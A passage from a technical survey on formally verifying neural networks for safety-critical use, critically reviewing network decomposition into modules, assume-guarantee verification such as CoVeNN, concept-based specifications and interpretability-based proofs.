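"Certified" is also weaker than "proved", because ε-ProVe judges each box from a sample of points and so is not sound in the sense used for verifiers. In the simulations, the target was for at most 0.5 per cent of the certified volume to violate the rules, with 99.99 per cent confidence. The shield does not check actions in the certified region, so it would not stop a violation there. A robot could also spend far more than 0.5 per cent of its time in the violating part of that region. An exact verifier might close this gap by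 checking the certified boxes one at a time, since the module has only 64 units.

Even an exact proof would establish nothing about the large Controller except that its outputs stay between $-1$ and $1$. The Controller could still misinterpret the instruction and send the robot to the wrong place. Corsi and colleagues also exclude hazards that a robot can detect only by interpreting the scene, such as a glass near the edge of a table.

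The rules themselves leave gaps. Restricting the next action does not prove that the robot never collides. The indoor robot's 11 lidar readings are 18 degrees apart, so at a distance of 20 centimetres a post about 6 centimetres wide could stand undetected between two of them. If obstacles are within 0.2 metres on both the far left and the far right, the rules together forbid turning left, turning right and moving forward, which are the robot's only actions. On the physical robot, the software replaces a missing lidar reading with the maximum range of 3 metres, so a failed beam looks like free space. A hazard analyst who applied the guide word "omission" to the lidar would probably have questioned this.

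### Submodules as Boolean circuits

In *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, Brassart and Simon train a few small networks alongside a large one, then convert the small ones into binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram is a compact form of a Boolean circuit, a function whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. A program can use the diagram to answer questions about all inputs at once, quickly and exactly.

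The system outputs the maximum of its networks' outputs, so it outputs 1 whenever any small network does. In a braking system where 1 means "brake", if engineers prove that a small network outputs 1 whenever an object is near, the car will brake in all those cases, whatever the large network does. But they cannot prove in this way that the car never brakes without reason, because the large network can output 1 on its own. The Safety module of Corsi and colleagues does not have this limitation, because it selects every action.

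Brassart and Simon tested the design on four data sets about people, with yes-or-no questions such as whether someone has diabetes. When each system had one small network, that network covered 75 to 94 per cent of the positive decisions. But it also wrongly gave a positive answer for 15 to 32 per cent of the negative cases, and the large network cannot correct these errors.

The conversion also quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. For a network with ten hidden neurons, it took 0.18 seconds with 10 inputs and 45 minutes with 25. The Safety modules of Corsi and colleagues have 64 hidden units and between 23 and 131 inputs, most of them continuous. Converting one of these modules would first require reducing every input to zeros and ones, and the diagram would probably still be far too large to build.

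## Separating a trained network into modules

Attempts to find modules in a trained network have often looked for one module per class in a classifier, which is a network that scores each of several classes and picks the one with the highest score. A module for the class "pedestrian" would contain only the neurons and weights that the network needs to tell pedestrians from everything else. The module would be smaller than the whole network, so a verifier that fails on the network might succeed on the module.

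### One module per class

Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, opened this line of research with networks that classify small images. To extract the module for the digit 0, for example, they take three steps:

1. They run training images of 0 through the network and delete the connections of neurons that stay off. The remaining network answers "0" to every image, because it has lost the parts that recognise other digits.
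2. They run images of other digits and restore the connections that matter most for recognising them.
3. They merge the outputs for the other nine digits into a single output that means "not 0".

To classify an image, a program runs all ten modules on it. If exactly one module outputs yes, the program returns that module's digit. Otherwise it returns the digit whose module gives the highest probability.

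Pan and Rajan tested 16 networks, each with one to four layers of 49 neurons. On average, the recombined modules were 0.01 percentage points less accurate than the original network. However, the modules of a network shared 40 to 75 per cent of their weights. Another version of the second step cut this overlap to 5 per cent or less in 12 of the 16 networks, but average accuracy fell to 23 per cent.

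The modules were meant for reuse and repair. In one test, Pan and Rajan trained a network on too few images of the digit 5, then replaced its module for 5 with one from a better network. Accuracy rose from 96.82 to 98.66 per cent without retraining. Engineers could repair a hazardous fault in the same way, provided the new module did not disturb the answers for other classes.

Later work extended the method to larger types of network. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (Pan and Rajan, 2021) applied it to convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Accuracy fell by 1.77 percentage points on average, but one network dropped from 85.3 to 78.6 per cent. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues, 2022) split 60 recurrent networks, which process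 text word by word, into modules, with an average accuracy loss of 0.6 per cent.

Separation after training can work badly when there are many classes. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (Ngo, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on a convolutional network that distinguishes 100 kinds of object. Across tasks that used between 2 and 100 of the classes, the original network averaged 78.2 per cent accuracy. Modules that two existing methods had cut from the same network reached 47.3 and 39 per cent.

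An alternative is to train the network so that it separates easily. *Modularizing while Training* (2023) adds two terms to the training objective. One rewards using the same small part of the network for inputs of the same class (cohesion), and the other penalises using the same part for different classes (coupling). *NeMo* (Bi, Qi and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to vision transformers by choosing individual neurons for each module. Ngo and colleagues use similar terms, plus a third that keeps the number of active neurons low. Their modules matched the original network's 78.2 per cent accuracy on the 100-class problem and averaged 5.9 per cent of its size.

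The modules of Ngo and colleagues are still not independent. In a ten-class network, pairs of modules shared on average more than 99 per cent of the weights in each of the first three convolutional layers, which detect simple features such as edges. In the last three, they shared less than 0.15 per cent. A fault in an early layer can therefore affect every module.

### Equal accuracy and equal behaviour

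All of these studies judge the modules mainly by accuracy, which measures how often a classifier is right but not which inputs it gets right. Suppose a network and its recombined modules both classify 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. They may make the same 50 mistakes, or the modules may correct all 50 and make 50 new ones, and so disagree with the network on 100 images. If the new mistakes include pedestrians classified as empty road, the modules can be more dangerous than the network even though their accuracy is the same.

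Pan and Rajan describe their recombined classifiers as functionally equivalent to the originals, but at least one is not. For a network that recognises letters, separation raised the accuracy from 91.88 to 95.33 per cent, which means that the answer changed for at least 276 of the 8,000 test images.

Research on compressed language models shows that two models can have the same accuracy but get different questions right. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compression turns some right answers wrong and a similar number of wrong answers right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 evaluations and found 145 in which the compressed model's accuracy was identical to the original's. In half of these, more than 7 per cent of the results had changed between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, about a third of the results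 changed on a test of 198 questions, 34 in each direction, though an exact tie is more likely on a small test.

Equivalence is a much stricter standard. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a definition for classifiers. Two networks $f$ and $g$ are top-1 equivalent on a set of inputs $X$ if they pick the same class every time:

$$\arg\max_i f_i(x) = \arg\max_i g_i(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

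If engineers have proved that $f$ never picks a forbidden class on $X$, the same holds for $g$. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) considers it highly unlikely that two different networks agree on every possible input. It notes that most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise and requires agreement only on images that resemble real ones.

### A definition of decompositionality

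In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) look for a standard between accuracy and equivalence. They focus on the decision boundary, the set of inputs where an arbitrarily small change can switch the network's answer from one class to another. When engineers separate the network, a photograph that clearly shows a lorry will probably keep its label, but one that the network only just classifies as a lorry may not.

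Let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the class that the original network picks and $\hat{y}^{\downarrow}(x)$ the class that the recombined modules pick. Let $N_\tau$ be the set of inputs within a distance $\tau$ of the boundary, $S$ the set of units in the network, and $S_k$ the units that module $k$ uses. The network is decomposable if its modules meet three conditions:

$$\Pr\left[\hat{y}^{\downarrow}(x) \ne \hat{y}(x) \mid x \in N_\tau\right] \le \varepsilon$$

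$$\frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|} \le \gamma \quad \text{for every two modules } i \ne j$$

$$\frac{|S_k|}{|S|} \le 1 - \eta \quad \text{for every module } k$$

The first condition limits how often the modules disagree with the original network near the boundary, so engineers can't cut the network up at random. The second limits the overlap between modules, and the third requires each module to be smaller than the network by at least the fraction $\eta$. Without these last two conditions, engineers could copy the whole network once for each class.

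Nobody can calculate the distance to the boundary directly for a large network, so Lee and colleagues instead use the margin, which is the highest score minus the second highest. If the scores for "lorry", "bus" and "car" are 2.1, 1.9 and 0.3, the margin is 0.2. They then measure the disagreement on the samples with the lowest margins.

### The SAVED procedure

Lee and colleagues test networks with a procedure called SAVED, which has four stages.

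1. **Class components.** The program makes one component for each class. It outputs the score for that class and the highest score among the others. Each component still contains the whole network, so the answers have not changed.
2. **Boundary inputs.** The program alters training inputs until the network's answer switches. It then checks the midpoint between the original and the altered input, keeps the half across which the answer changes, and repeats. This produces inputs very close to the boundary, which the program adds to the ordinary data.
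3. **Learned masks.** For each component, the program learns a mask, a list of on-off switches for the neurons. It rewards masks that preserve the component's answers, especially near the boundary, and that switch off many neurons. The weights stay as they were. The program finally removes the neurons that the mask has switched off.
4. **Evaluation.** The program recombines the components by picking the class whose component gives it the highest score, and checks the three conditions.

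The experiments used $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.3$. The boundary inputs for the evaluation were the 20 per cent of samples with the lowest margins. The masks were meant to remove half of the units from each component.

### Which networks pass

Lee and colleagues tested SAVED on BERT-small, a small language network, using two datasets: DBPedia-14, which contains encyclopaedia entries in 14 categories, and AG News, which contains news stories in four. On DBPedia-14 they also compared the learned masks with two existing pruning methods. Wanda ranks weights by their size and how active their inputs are, and MI pruning ranks neurons by how much information their activity carries about the class.

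| Data | Method | Disagreement | Greatest overlap | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14 | Learned masks | 0.052 | 0.363 | Yes |
| DBPedia-14 | Learned masks that start from the largest weights | 0.127 | 0.922 | No |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, removing single weights | 0.010 | 0.994 | No |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, removing whole neurons | 0.380 | 0.989 | No |
| DBPedia-14 | MI pruning, removing whole neurons | 0.349 | 0.867 | No |
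| AG News | Learned masks | 0.213 | 0.395 | No |

Wanda had the lowest disagreement, 0.97 per cent, when it removed single weights. But its modules overlapped by 99.4 per cent, so it had in effect produced the same smaller network 14 times instead of decomposing the original. That smaller network may still be a useful replacement for the original.

The overlap of 0.363, though apparently much better, is weak evidence that the modules divide the network's work between them. Two modules that each keep a random half of the units will, on average, share a quarter of all units and use three quarters between them, which gives an overlap of a third. The greatest overlap between the learned modules was slightly higher, so the masks did no better than chance on this measure. With the masks applied, quite different halves of the network can each do their part of the classification.

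Separation also failed for two image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For both ResNet-34, a convolutional network, and DeiT-small, a vision transformer, masks that removed whole neurons produced separate modules, but their answers disagreed too much with the original network's. Masks that removed single weights could preserve the answers, but only when the modules overlapped almost completely.

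Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers are easier to decompose than vision networks, because vision networks spread the information about each class over many shared features. The evidence for a general difference is thin. The same type of language network passed on one set of texts and failed on the other, and the image networks were tested on only one set of photographs. Training may matter as much as network type. The convolutional networks that Ngo and colleagues trained for separation kept almost all of their accuracy, but those results don't show how often their answers changed near the boundary.

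### Average agreement and worst-case safety

Even in the one successful case, the modules could change many of the network's answers. On DBPedia-14 they disagreed with the network on 5.2 per cent of the lowest-margin fifth of inputs, and so on at least about 1 per cent of all inputs. At that rate, a camera system classifying ten images per second would change about six answers per minute. Most of these changes might be harmless, and some might correct the original network's mistakes. But the disagreement rate doesn't show which changes are hazardous, and safety functions in continuous use must not fail dangerously more than once in 100,000 hours.

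A test of average agreement can miss a fault in the toy steering network. Suppose the repaired version is the original network, and separation brings back the old spike, so that the car steers right in a band 1.5 centimetres wide. If all positions between 1 and 1.5 metres are equally likely, the two versions disagree about left and right in 3 per cent of cases, and the modules would pass a test with a limit of 10 per cent. They fail under the approach of Lee and colleagues, because the disagreement is 15 per cent among the fifth of positions where the repaired network's command is weakest. But if separation created the spike near 1.4 metres, where the repaired network steers firmly left, those low-margin positions would not include it and the measured disagreement would be zero.

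An average over classes can also hide a bad module. On DBPedia-14, the best component disagreed with the original on 1.7 per cent of boundary inputs and the worst on 50.7 per cent. Lee and colleagues reply that their definition applies to the recombined classifier, where other components can compensate for one component's errors. This is a fair defence of the definition, but not of its use for safety. If 14 classes are equally common near the boundary, modules that get every boundary input of one class wrong and agree on all the others disagree on only 7.1 per cent of boundary inputs, so they would pass even if that class were "pedestrian". Engineers could prevent this by setting a separate limit for each class, with a stricter one where the hazard is more severe.

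The step from the sample to the whole boundary has a more basic problem. Lee and colleagues present a theorem according to which, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the disagreement measured on low-margin samples differs from the disagreement in the true boundary neighbourhood by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples. For DBPedia-14, with $\delta = 0.05$, they add a correction of 0.0115 and obtain an upper limit of 6.4 per cent. This correction corresponds to about 14,000 low-margin samples.

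The formula is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average of the same population. But inputs with low margins and inputs near the boundary are different populations. An input very close to the boundary can still have a large margin if scores change steeply there. For example, one centimetre before the toy network's command switches to the right, the command is still about 2 degrees to the left. Inputs far from any boundary can also have small margins where scores change slowly.

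The error can be large even if every input near the boundary has a low margin. If the true neighbourhood makes up a tenth of the low-margin inputs and contains all the disagreements, a disagreement rate of 5.2 per cent among low-margin inputs means a rate of 52 per cent near the boundary. The theorem's proof does not account for this because it treats the low-margin inputs and the neighbourhood as the same population. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their low-margin set is a practical substitute for the neighbourhood and not a sound over-approximation of it. Their result is therefore a statistical statement about low-margin inputs of the kind they sampled.

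If the modules replace the original network in service, engineers can verify the recombined modules directly, and the modules need to agree with the original only for earlier test results to carry over. If the original stays in service and engineers use the modules only to analyse it, a proof that the modules satisfy a property applies to the original only if the two agree on every input that the property covers.

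Some verifiers can prove statements of this kind. *NeuroDiff* (2020) introduces a program that compares two similar networks neuron by neuron and bounds the difference between their outputs for every input in a box. The repaired steering network's command never rises above $-0.46$ degrees in the required range, so a proof that a smaller version always stays within 0.4 degrees of it would show that the smaller version also steers left.

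The same idea gives a rule for combining class modules. Suppose engineers prove, separately for each class, that the module's score differs from the original score by at most $e$ for every input in $X$. The winning score can then fall by at most $e$ and a rival score can rise by at most $e$, so the recombined modules pick the same class wherever the original network's margin is greater than $2e$. The guarantee does not cover the low-margin inputs, which are the ones SAVED samples. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool with a similar restriction, which proves agreement where the original network is sufficiently confident. On pruned networks for analysing particle collisions, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times faster than α,β-CROWN.

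### Whether modules speed up verification

Lee and colleagues state in their introduction that decomposition significantly improves the scalability of verification, but none of their experiments measures this. They report disagreement, overlap and size, but not how long any verifier takes to run. In discussing limitations, they leave to future work whether the modules are useful for verification. They conclude only that the work required for verification should depend on the size of the components if engineers can verify them independently.

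That condition is hard to meet for a classifier, because its answer depends on a comparison between modules. Suppose the property is that the system never answers "empty road" when a pedestrian is ahead. Engineers can prove this by analysing each module separately if they find a number $c$ such that the "empty road" score is always at most $c$ and the "pedestrian" score is always above $c$. But the first score might range from 0 to 3 and the second from 1 to 4, with the second always exactly one point higher. The property then holds, but no such $c$ exists, so the verifier has to analyse both modules together. If each module keeps half of the network's units, the pair is as large as the original network.

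## Cutting a network between layers and proving each part

Cutting a network between two layers preserves its answers exactly, which separating it into class modules may not do. The early layers calculate a list of intermediate values, and the late layers turn that list into the output. A verifier can work on one part at a time if engineers can state which values may pass from the first part to the second.

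### Combining two proofs

Let $N_1$ be the early part of the network, $N_2$ the late part, $A$ the set of inputs that a property covers and $G$ the set of permitted outputs. Suppose there is a set $I$ of intermediate values such that

$$N_1(x) \in I \;\text{ for every } x \in A \qquad \text{and} \qquad N_2(z) \in G \;\text{ for every } z \in I$$

Then the whole network maps every input in $A$ to an output in $G$. This is a simple form of assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the early part guarantees $I$ and the late part assumes it. Values flow in one direction, so the circular dependence between lane keeping and cruise control does not arise. If there are more than two parts, engineers apply the rule once at each cut.

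Finding $I$ is the hard part. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) identifies the choice of assumptions as the main challenge of assume-guarantee reasoning in general. *PdF*, a project description from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes writing assumptions by hand for a neural network as nearly impossible, because people mostly cannot interpret the intermediate values.

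In the earlier one-input network, $y = h_1 + h_2$ is the absolute value of an input between $-1$ and $1$ and must not exceed 1.5. If engineers cut the network after the two units and use interval bounds as $I$, the resulting box contains the point where both units are 1 and $y$ is 2. The proof for the late part therefore fails, although the property is true.

A smaller box would not help, because each unit reaches 1 for some input. Adding the condition $h_1 + h_2 \le 1$ to $I$ completes the proof. Linear relaxation did not need this condition on the uncut network because it traced both units back to $x$, but a cut that passes on only a range for each unit loses that connection.

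An $I$ that is too small is worse than one that is too large. Suppose the requirement were $y \le 0.9$, which is false because $y$ is 1 when $x$ is 1. An engineer who had tried only inputs between $-0.4$ and $0.4$ might choose an $I$ in which both units lie between 0 and 0.4. The late part then meets the requirement, since $y$ is at most 0.8. But larger inputs make the early part produce values outside $I$, so the proof about the late part, though correct, doesn't show that the whole network meets the requirement.

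### How CoVeNN finds the intermediate set

Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, automate the search for $I$ with a tool called CoVeNN. Their main aim is to save memory. The leading verifiers run on graphics cards and abort if a network needs more memory than the card has. CoVeNN runs an existing verifier on one part of the network at a time:

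1. It chooses the cuts. It prefers places between whole layers where few values pass, because this keeps $I$ simple. It also prefers late cuts and parts as large as the verifier can handle.
2. The verifier calculates a coarse range for every value at each cut. If these ranges are enough to prove the property for the last part, CoVeNN stops.
3. Otherwise, CoVeNN searches for inputs that make each value as low or as high as possible. The resulting sampled range is usually too narrow, because the search can miss the extremes.
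4. For the values with the widest ranges, CoVeNN tries limits between the sampled and the coarse ones. The new upper limit is $U_{\text{sampled}} + F\,(U_{\text{coarse}} - U_{\text{sampled}})$, where $F$ is a fraction such as one third.
5. The verifier tries to prove the new limits. If it cannot prove that a value stays above $-3$, it may still prove that the value never falls more than 1 below that. CoVeNN then uses $-4$, which is a proved limit.
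6. The verifier tries the last part again with the improved ranges. If this fails, CoVeNN repeats the process from step 3, for up to four rounds.

Sampling only supplies guesses in this procedure. The verifier proves every range the final proof relies on, so a poor sample can waste time but cannot make the proof wrong.

Duong and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose inputs satisfy $-2 \le x_1 \le 2$ and $-1 \le x_2 \le 1$. The property is that output $y_1$ is always greater than $y_2$. Two values, $n_1$ and $n_2$, pass through the cut:

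| Range | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | Early part stays inside | Property holds for every point inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | $-5$ to $5$ | $-10$ to $10$ | Proved | Not proved |
| Sampled | $-2$ to $2$ | $-4$ to $4$ | False | True, but of no use |
| Interpolated | $-3$ to $3$ | $-5$ to $5$ | Not proved | True, but of no use |
| Loosened | $-4$ to $4$ | $-7$ to $7$ | Proved | Proved |

The property must hold throughout the sampled and interpolated boxes because they lie inside the loosened one, but the early part may produce values outside them. The coarse box contains every value the early part can produce, but the property doesn't hold throughout it. Only the loosened box satisfies both halves of the rule. The numbers are illustrative. Going halfway from the sampled to the coarse limits, as the example describes, would give 3.5 and 7 instead of 3 and 5.

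Besides saving memory, cutting a network can make the verification problem fit on optimisation hardware that has a limited number of binary variables. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) does this by bounding the early layers with a box and giving only the late layers to the hardware.

### Results on deep networks

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks with 20 properties each, using a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and a limit of one hour per property. Four networks were ResNets, which classify small photographs. The other three were autoencoders, which compress a photograph into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. The table gives the number of properties proved, with NeuralSAT or α,β-CROWN working either alone or inside CoVeNN:

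| Network | Layers | NeuralSAT alone | α,β-CROWN alone | CoVeNN, coarse ranges only | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic autoencoder | 20 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 4 |
| Wide autoencoder | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Deep autoencoder | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| ResNet | 20 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| ResNet | 38 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet | 56 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 17 |
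| ResNet | 110 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | | 14 | 11 | 45 | 95 | 59 |

CoVeNN did not cut the 20-layer ResNet and proved exactly as much as the verifier alone. It cut the 110-layer ResNet into three parts and proved 13 of the 20 properties, where neither verifier alone had proved any. Those 13 proofs needed only the coarse ranges, so the whole gain came from the cuts. On the 56-layer ResNet and the autoencoders, most of the gain came from tightening the ranges.

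The total of 95 is nearly seven times what NeuralSAT proved alone, but this ratio depends heavily on the choice of networks, because Duong and colleagues deliberately looked for problems that existing tools couldn't solve. Their results show that cutting lets a verifier handle deeper networks on the same card, but not that it would prove seven times as many problems in general. The memory limit still matters, since ten of the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues evaluated in 2026 ran on a card with 24 GB.

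A proof from CoVeNN is also only as reliable as the verifier it uses, and it reached the total of 95 with NeuralSAT, which has reported false properties as proved. The ResNet results are somewhat reassuring, because α,β-CROWN proved almost as many properties on those networks (49, compared with 51 for NeuralSAT). α,β-CROWN's total is much lower because of the autoencoders, which contain a type of layer that several of its optimisations do not support.

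CoVeNN returns either a proof or "unknown". It never returns a counterexample because, even if the verifier finds a point in $I$ for which the late part gives a forbidden output, there may be no input that produces this point. For example, no input makes both units of the one-input network 1. Engineers can still search for counterexamples by running the whole network, which takes far less memory than a proof. For 42 of the 140 properties, no tool in the study reached a verdict.

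None of the properties came from a hazard analysis. The ResNet properties concern only robustness around one photograph, and the autoencoder properties require the reconstruction to stay close to the original photograph. The rule for combining proofs would work just as well for a property derived from a hazard, but engineers would first have to define the set $A$.

### Patterns of active neurons

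The set $I$ can be described by which neurons are on and which are off, instead of by a list of ranges, as in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019). Suppose the last hidden layer has two ReLU units, $a$ and $b$, and the scores for two classes are $a - b$ and $b - a$. If $a$ is on and $b$ is off, then $a > 0$ and $b = 0$, so this pattern guarantees that the first class scores higher, whatever the exact value of $a$.

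To find such patterns in a larger network, Gopinath and colleagues run the network on many inputs, record which neurons in a layer are on, and train a decision tree to predict the output from this record. Each path through the tree gives a candidate pattern. A verifier then has to prove that the pattern implies the output and that every input in $A$ produces the pattern.

One test of this method used a network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, one of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance. One property requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" for a certain set of distant aircraft. The solver Reluplex took 31 minutes to prove it for the whole network. When the proof was split at a pattern in the fifth layer, Reluplex took five minutes for the late part and two for the early part. Learning patterns for all the layers took another four and a half minutes. However, the proof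 for the late part succeeded only when the pattern fixed the state of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

For two other properties, no single pattern covered all the relevant training inputs, so Gopinath and colleagues divided each proof into many checks that ran in parallel. The longest check took 2 hours and 10 minutes, for a property on which Reluplex alone had not finished after 12 hours. The total computing time across all the checks may have been much greater.

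Current verifiers no longer need this help with collision avoidance, but a pattern, unlike ranges calculated for a single property, can be reused. Once a verifier has proved that a pattern implies "clear of conflict", engineers can use that result for every other property that requires the same advice.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that Gopinath's group has since developed from the method. The tool's rules can also set thresholds, such as requiring a neuron's value to be at most 5.02. In one example, a rule for recognising the digit 2 held for all 917 training images it covered but for only 94.66 per cent of the new images it covered, which is why the rules need proofs. If the tool cannot prove a rule for the region its training images span, it shrinks the region, if necessary to a single image, for which the proof is certain to succeed. Engineers therefore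 have to check how large a region a "proved" rule covers.

### A classifier for "the road bends right"

For a network that reads camera images, engineers may not be able to define $A$, because nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a list of conditions on pixels. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) get around this by cutting a network between layers. The network, developed by Audi, turns a camera image into the next point and direction for a car to follow. It is meant as a backup for a conventional system that detects objects and lane markings separately.

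People first label training images according to whether the road bends right. Cheng and colleagues then train a small classifier $h$ to reproduce these labels from the values in one of the network's last layers. The verifier looks for intermediate values $z$ such that

$$h(z) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad N_2(z) \text{ is a forbidden output}$$

If there are none, the network never gives the forbidden output when the classifier detects a right-hand bend. The verifier analyses only the classifier and the last few layers, so the size of the rest of the network doesn't matter.

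The verifier also needs a range of values for $z$. Ranges calculated from all possible pixel values would be sound but would include values that only meaningless images produce. Cheng and colleagues instead use the ranges that occur in the training data. If a neuron's value was always between $-0.1$ and $0.6$ in training, the verifier checks only that range. Nobody has proved that the early layers stay within these ranges, so this $I$ could be too small, like the one based on inputs between $-0.4$ and $0.4$. A monitor in the car therefore checks the values for every new image and raises a warning if one falls outside its range. The proof applies only when the monitor raises no warning.

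Ranges for single neurons were often too loose, so Cheng and colleagues also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. This captures some of the relationships between neuron values that single-neuron ranges leave out.

Using training images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, they proved under these conditions that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, and they suspect the network itself is at fault. The missing proof matters because a car that goes straight on in a bend also leaves the road.

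### When the classifier is wrong

The method assumes that a classifier that is right on all its training images is also right on every other image. This is very unlikely, since the same assumption about the main network would make verification unnecessary. If the classifier reports a bend on a straight road, the verifier has to cover more cases than necessary, which makes the proof harder but not wrong. If the classifier misses a bend, the proof doesn't cover that image.

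Cheng and colleagues address this by letting $\gamma$ be the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend that the classifier misses. They conclude that the safety claim holds with probability $1 - \gamma$ if the network's outputs are also safe for all the training images. But $\gamma$ is a share of all images, including those of straight roads. Suppose 5 per cent of images show a right-hand bend and $\gamma$ is 1 per cent. The claim then holds with probability 99 per cent, yet the classifier misses one right-hand bend in five. Engineers also have to estimate $\gamma$ from a sample, so they again face the difficulty of demonstrating very low failure rates by testing.

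A more serious problem is that the classifier and the late layers use the same intermediate values. If glare hides a bend and the early layers represent the road as straight, the classifier will probably report no bend and the network will probably steer straight ahead. The proof would exclude the images on which the network is most likely to fail. The proof can show that the network responds properly to a bend that its early layers have detected, but whether they detect bends still has to be tested.

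The classifier failed for some conditions. When Cheng and colleagues trained one to detect vehicles in neighbouring lanes, it did little better than chance. They attribute this to late layers discarding information that is irrelevant to the output. If so, the failure is a useful warning, because the late layers cannot take account of a vehicle that leaves no trace in the intermediate values. Another component would then have to prevent a collision. Cutting the network at an earlier layer might preserve the information, but the verifier would have to analyse more of the network.

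### Specifications in terms of concepts

The classifier of Cheng and colleagues needs labelled images for every condition. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) avoid most of this labelling by using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP converts images and text into vectors (lists of numbers), and an image's vector points in a similar direction to the vector of a caption that fits it. The direction for a concept such as "metallic" is the average of the vectors for several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object".

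Mangal and colleagues tested the idea on a ResNet that sorts photographs into ten classes. They cut it before its last layer and fitted a linear map from the 512 values at the cut to CLIP's embedding space, which lets them measure how strongly those values express each concept. A typical property is that whenever the network classifies a photograph as a truck, the concept "wheels" is stronger than "wings". The part after the cut is a single linear layer, so a solver could check each property in a few seconds at most.

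The properties held only in small regions. Mangal and colleagues first used a box around the intermediate values of all the images that the network had classified as trucks. Many properties were violated in this box, often, they thought, because it contained values that no realistic image would produce. They then divided the images into smaller groups using neuron patterns, which they found with Gopinath and colleagues' method. The violations became smaller, but some of the boxes in which every property held contained values from only one image.

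The soundness of the proofs also depends on the map between the two models. In one photograph, the ResNet mistakes a plane for a ship. CLIP recognises the plane when it receives the photograph directly, but the ResNet's intermediate values, once mapped into CLIP's numbers, also give "ship". The error occurred before the cut, so the concept measured after the cut was wrong too. The hidden bend poses the same problem, and a better vision-language model would not solve it as long as the concepts come from the network's own intermediate values.

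Applying CLIP directly to the image would give a more independent judgement, but the verifier would have to analyse CLIP's image layers as well as the whole ResNet, so the cut would save no work. Engineers would still have to specify which images the property covers. Mangal and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to define the set of realistic images mathematically without leaving some out or including meaningless ones.

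## Using internal mechanisms in a proof

Engineers can use a concept such as "wheels" to state a property of a network's intermediate values, but the concept does not explain how the network computes those values. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by reverse-engineering a trained network into parts that people can understand. They look for features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input, such as a wheel in a photograph, that the network represents in one neuron or in a combination of many. A circuit is a set of connected components that produces a particular behaviour.

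### Explanations and guarantees

The first unit of the toy steering network is a simple circuit that steers the car back towards the lane centre by two degrees for every metre the car is off centre. An analyst might therefore explain the whole network with the function $g(x) = -2x$, which predicts all eleven test results exactly. This explanation is wrong only between 1.21 and 1.25 metres, where the other three units add up to 4 degrees of steering to the right.

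To use an explanation in a proof, engineers need a limit $E$ on how far the network's output can rise above the explained output:

$$f(x) \le g(x) + E \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

In the repaired network, the three other units form a bump that rises by 100 degrees per metre over two centimetres and then falls back to zero, so $E$ is 2. The command is then at most $-2 + 2 = 0$, so the car never steers right. An analyst who hasn't recognised the bump has to assume the worst case for each unit separately. Interval arithmetic does this, which is why its bound was 52 degrees to the right. The proof from the bump also avoids the split that linear relaxation needed.

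### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting weights, and the networks were right for 99.92 per cent of inputs on average.

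The networks have a single attention layer, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. One circuit sets the weights, and when a number goes up by one, its weight grows by a factor of about 3.4. A second circuit copies the numbers with the most weight to the output by raising their scores. If the input is 12, 50, 30, 47, the 50 gets about 40 times as much weight as the 47, and the network answers 50. The input 50, 49, 49, 49 is harder because the 50 gets only about 53 per cent of the weight. Small contributions from elsewhere in the network, such as a direct path from the last number to the output, can then affect the answer.

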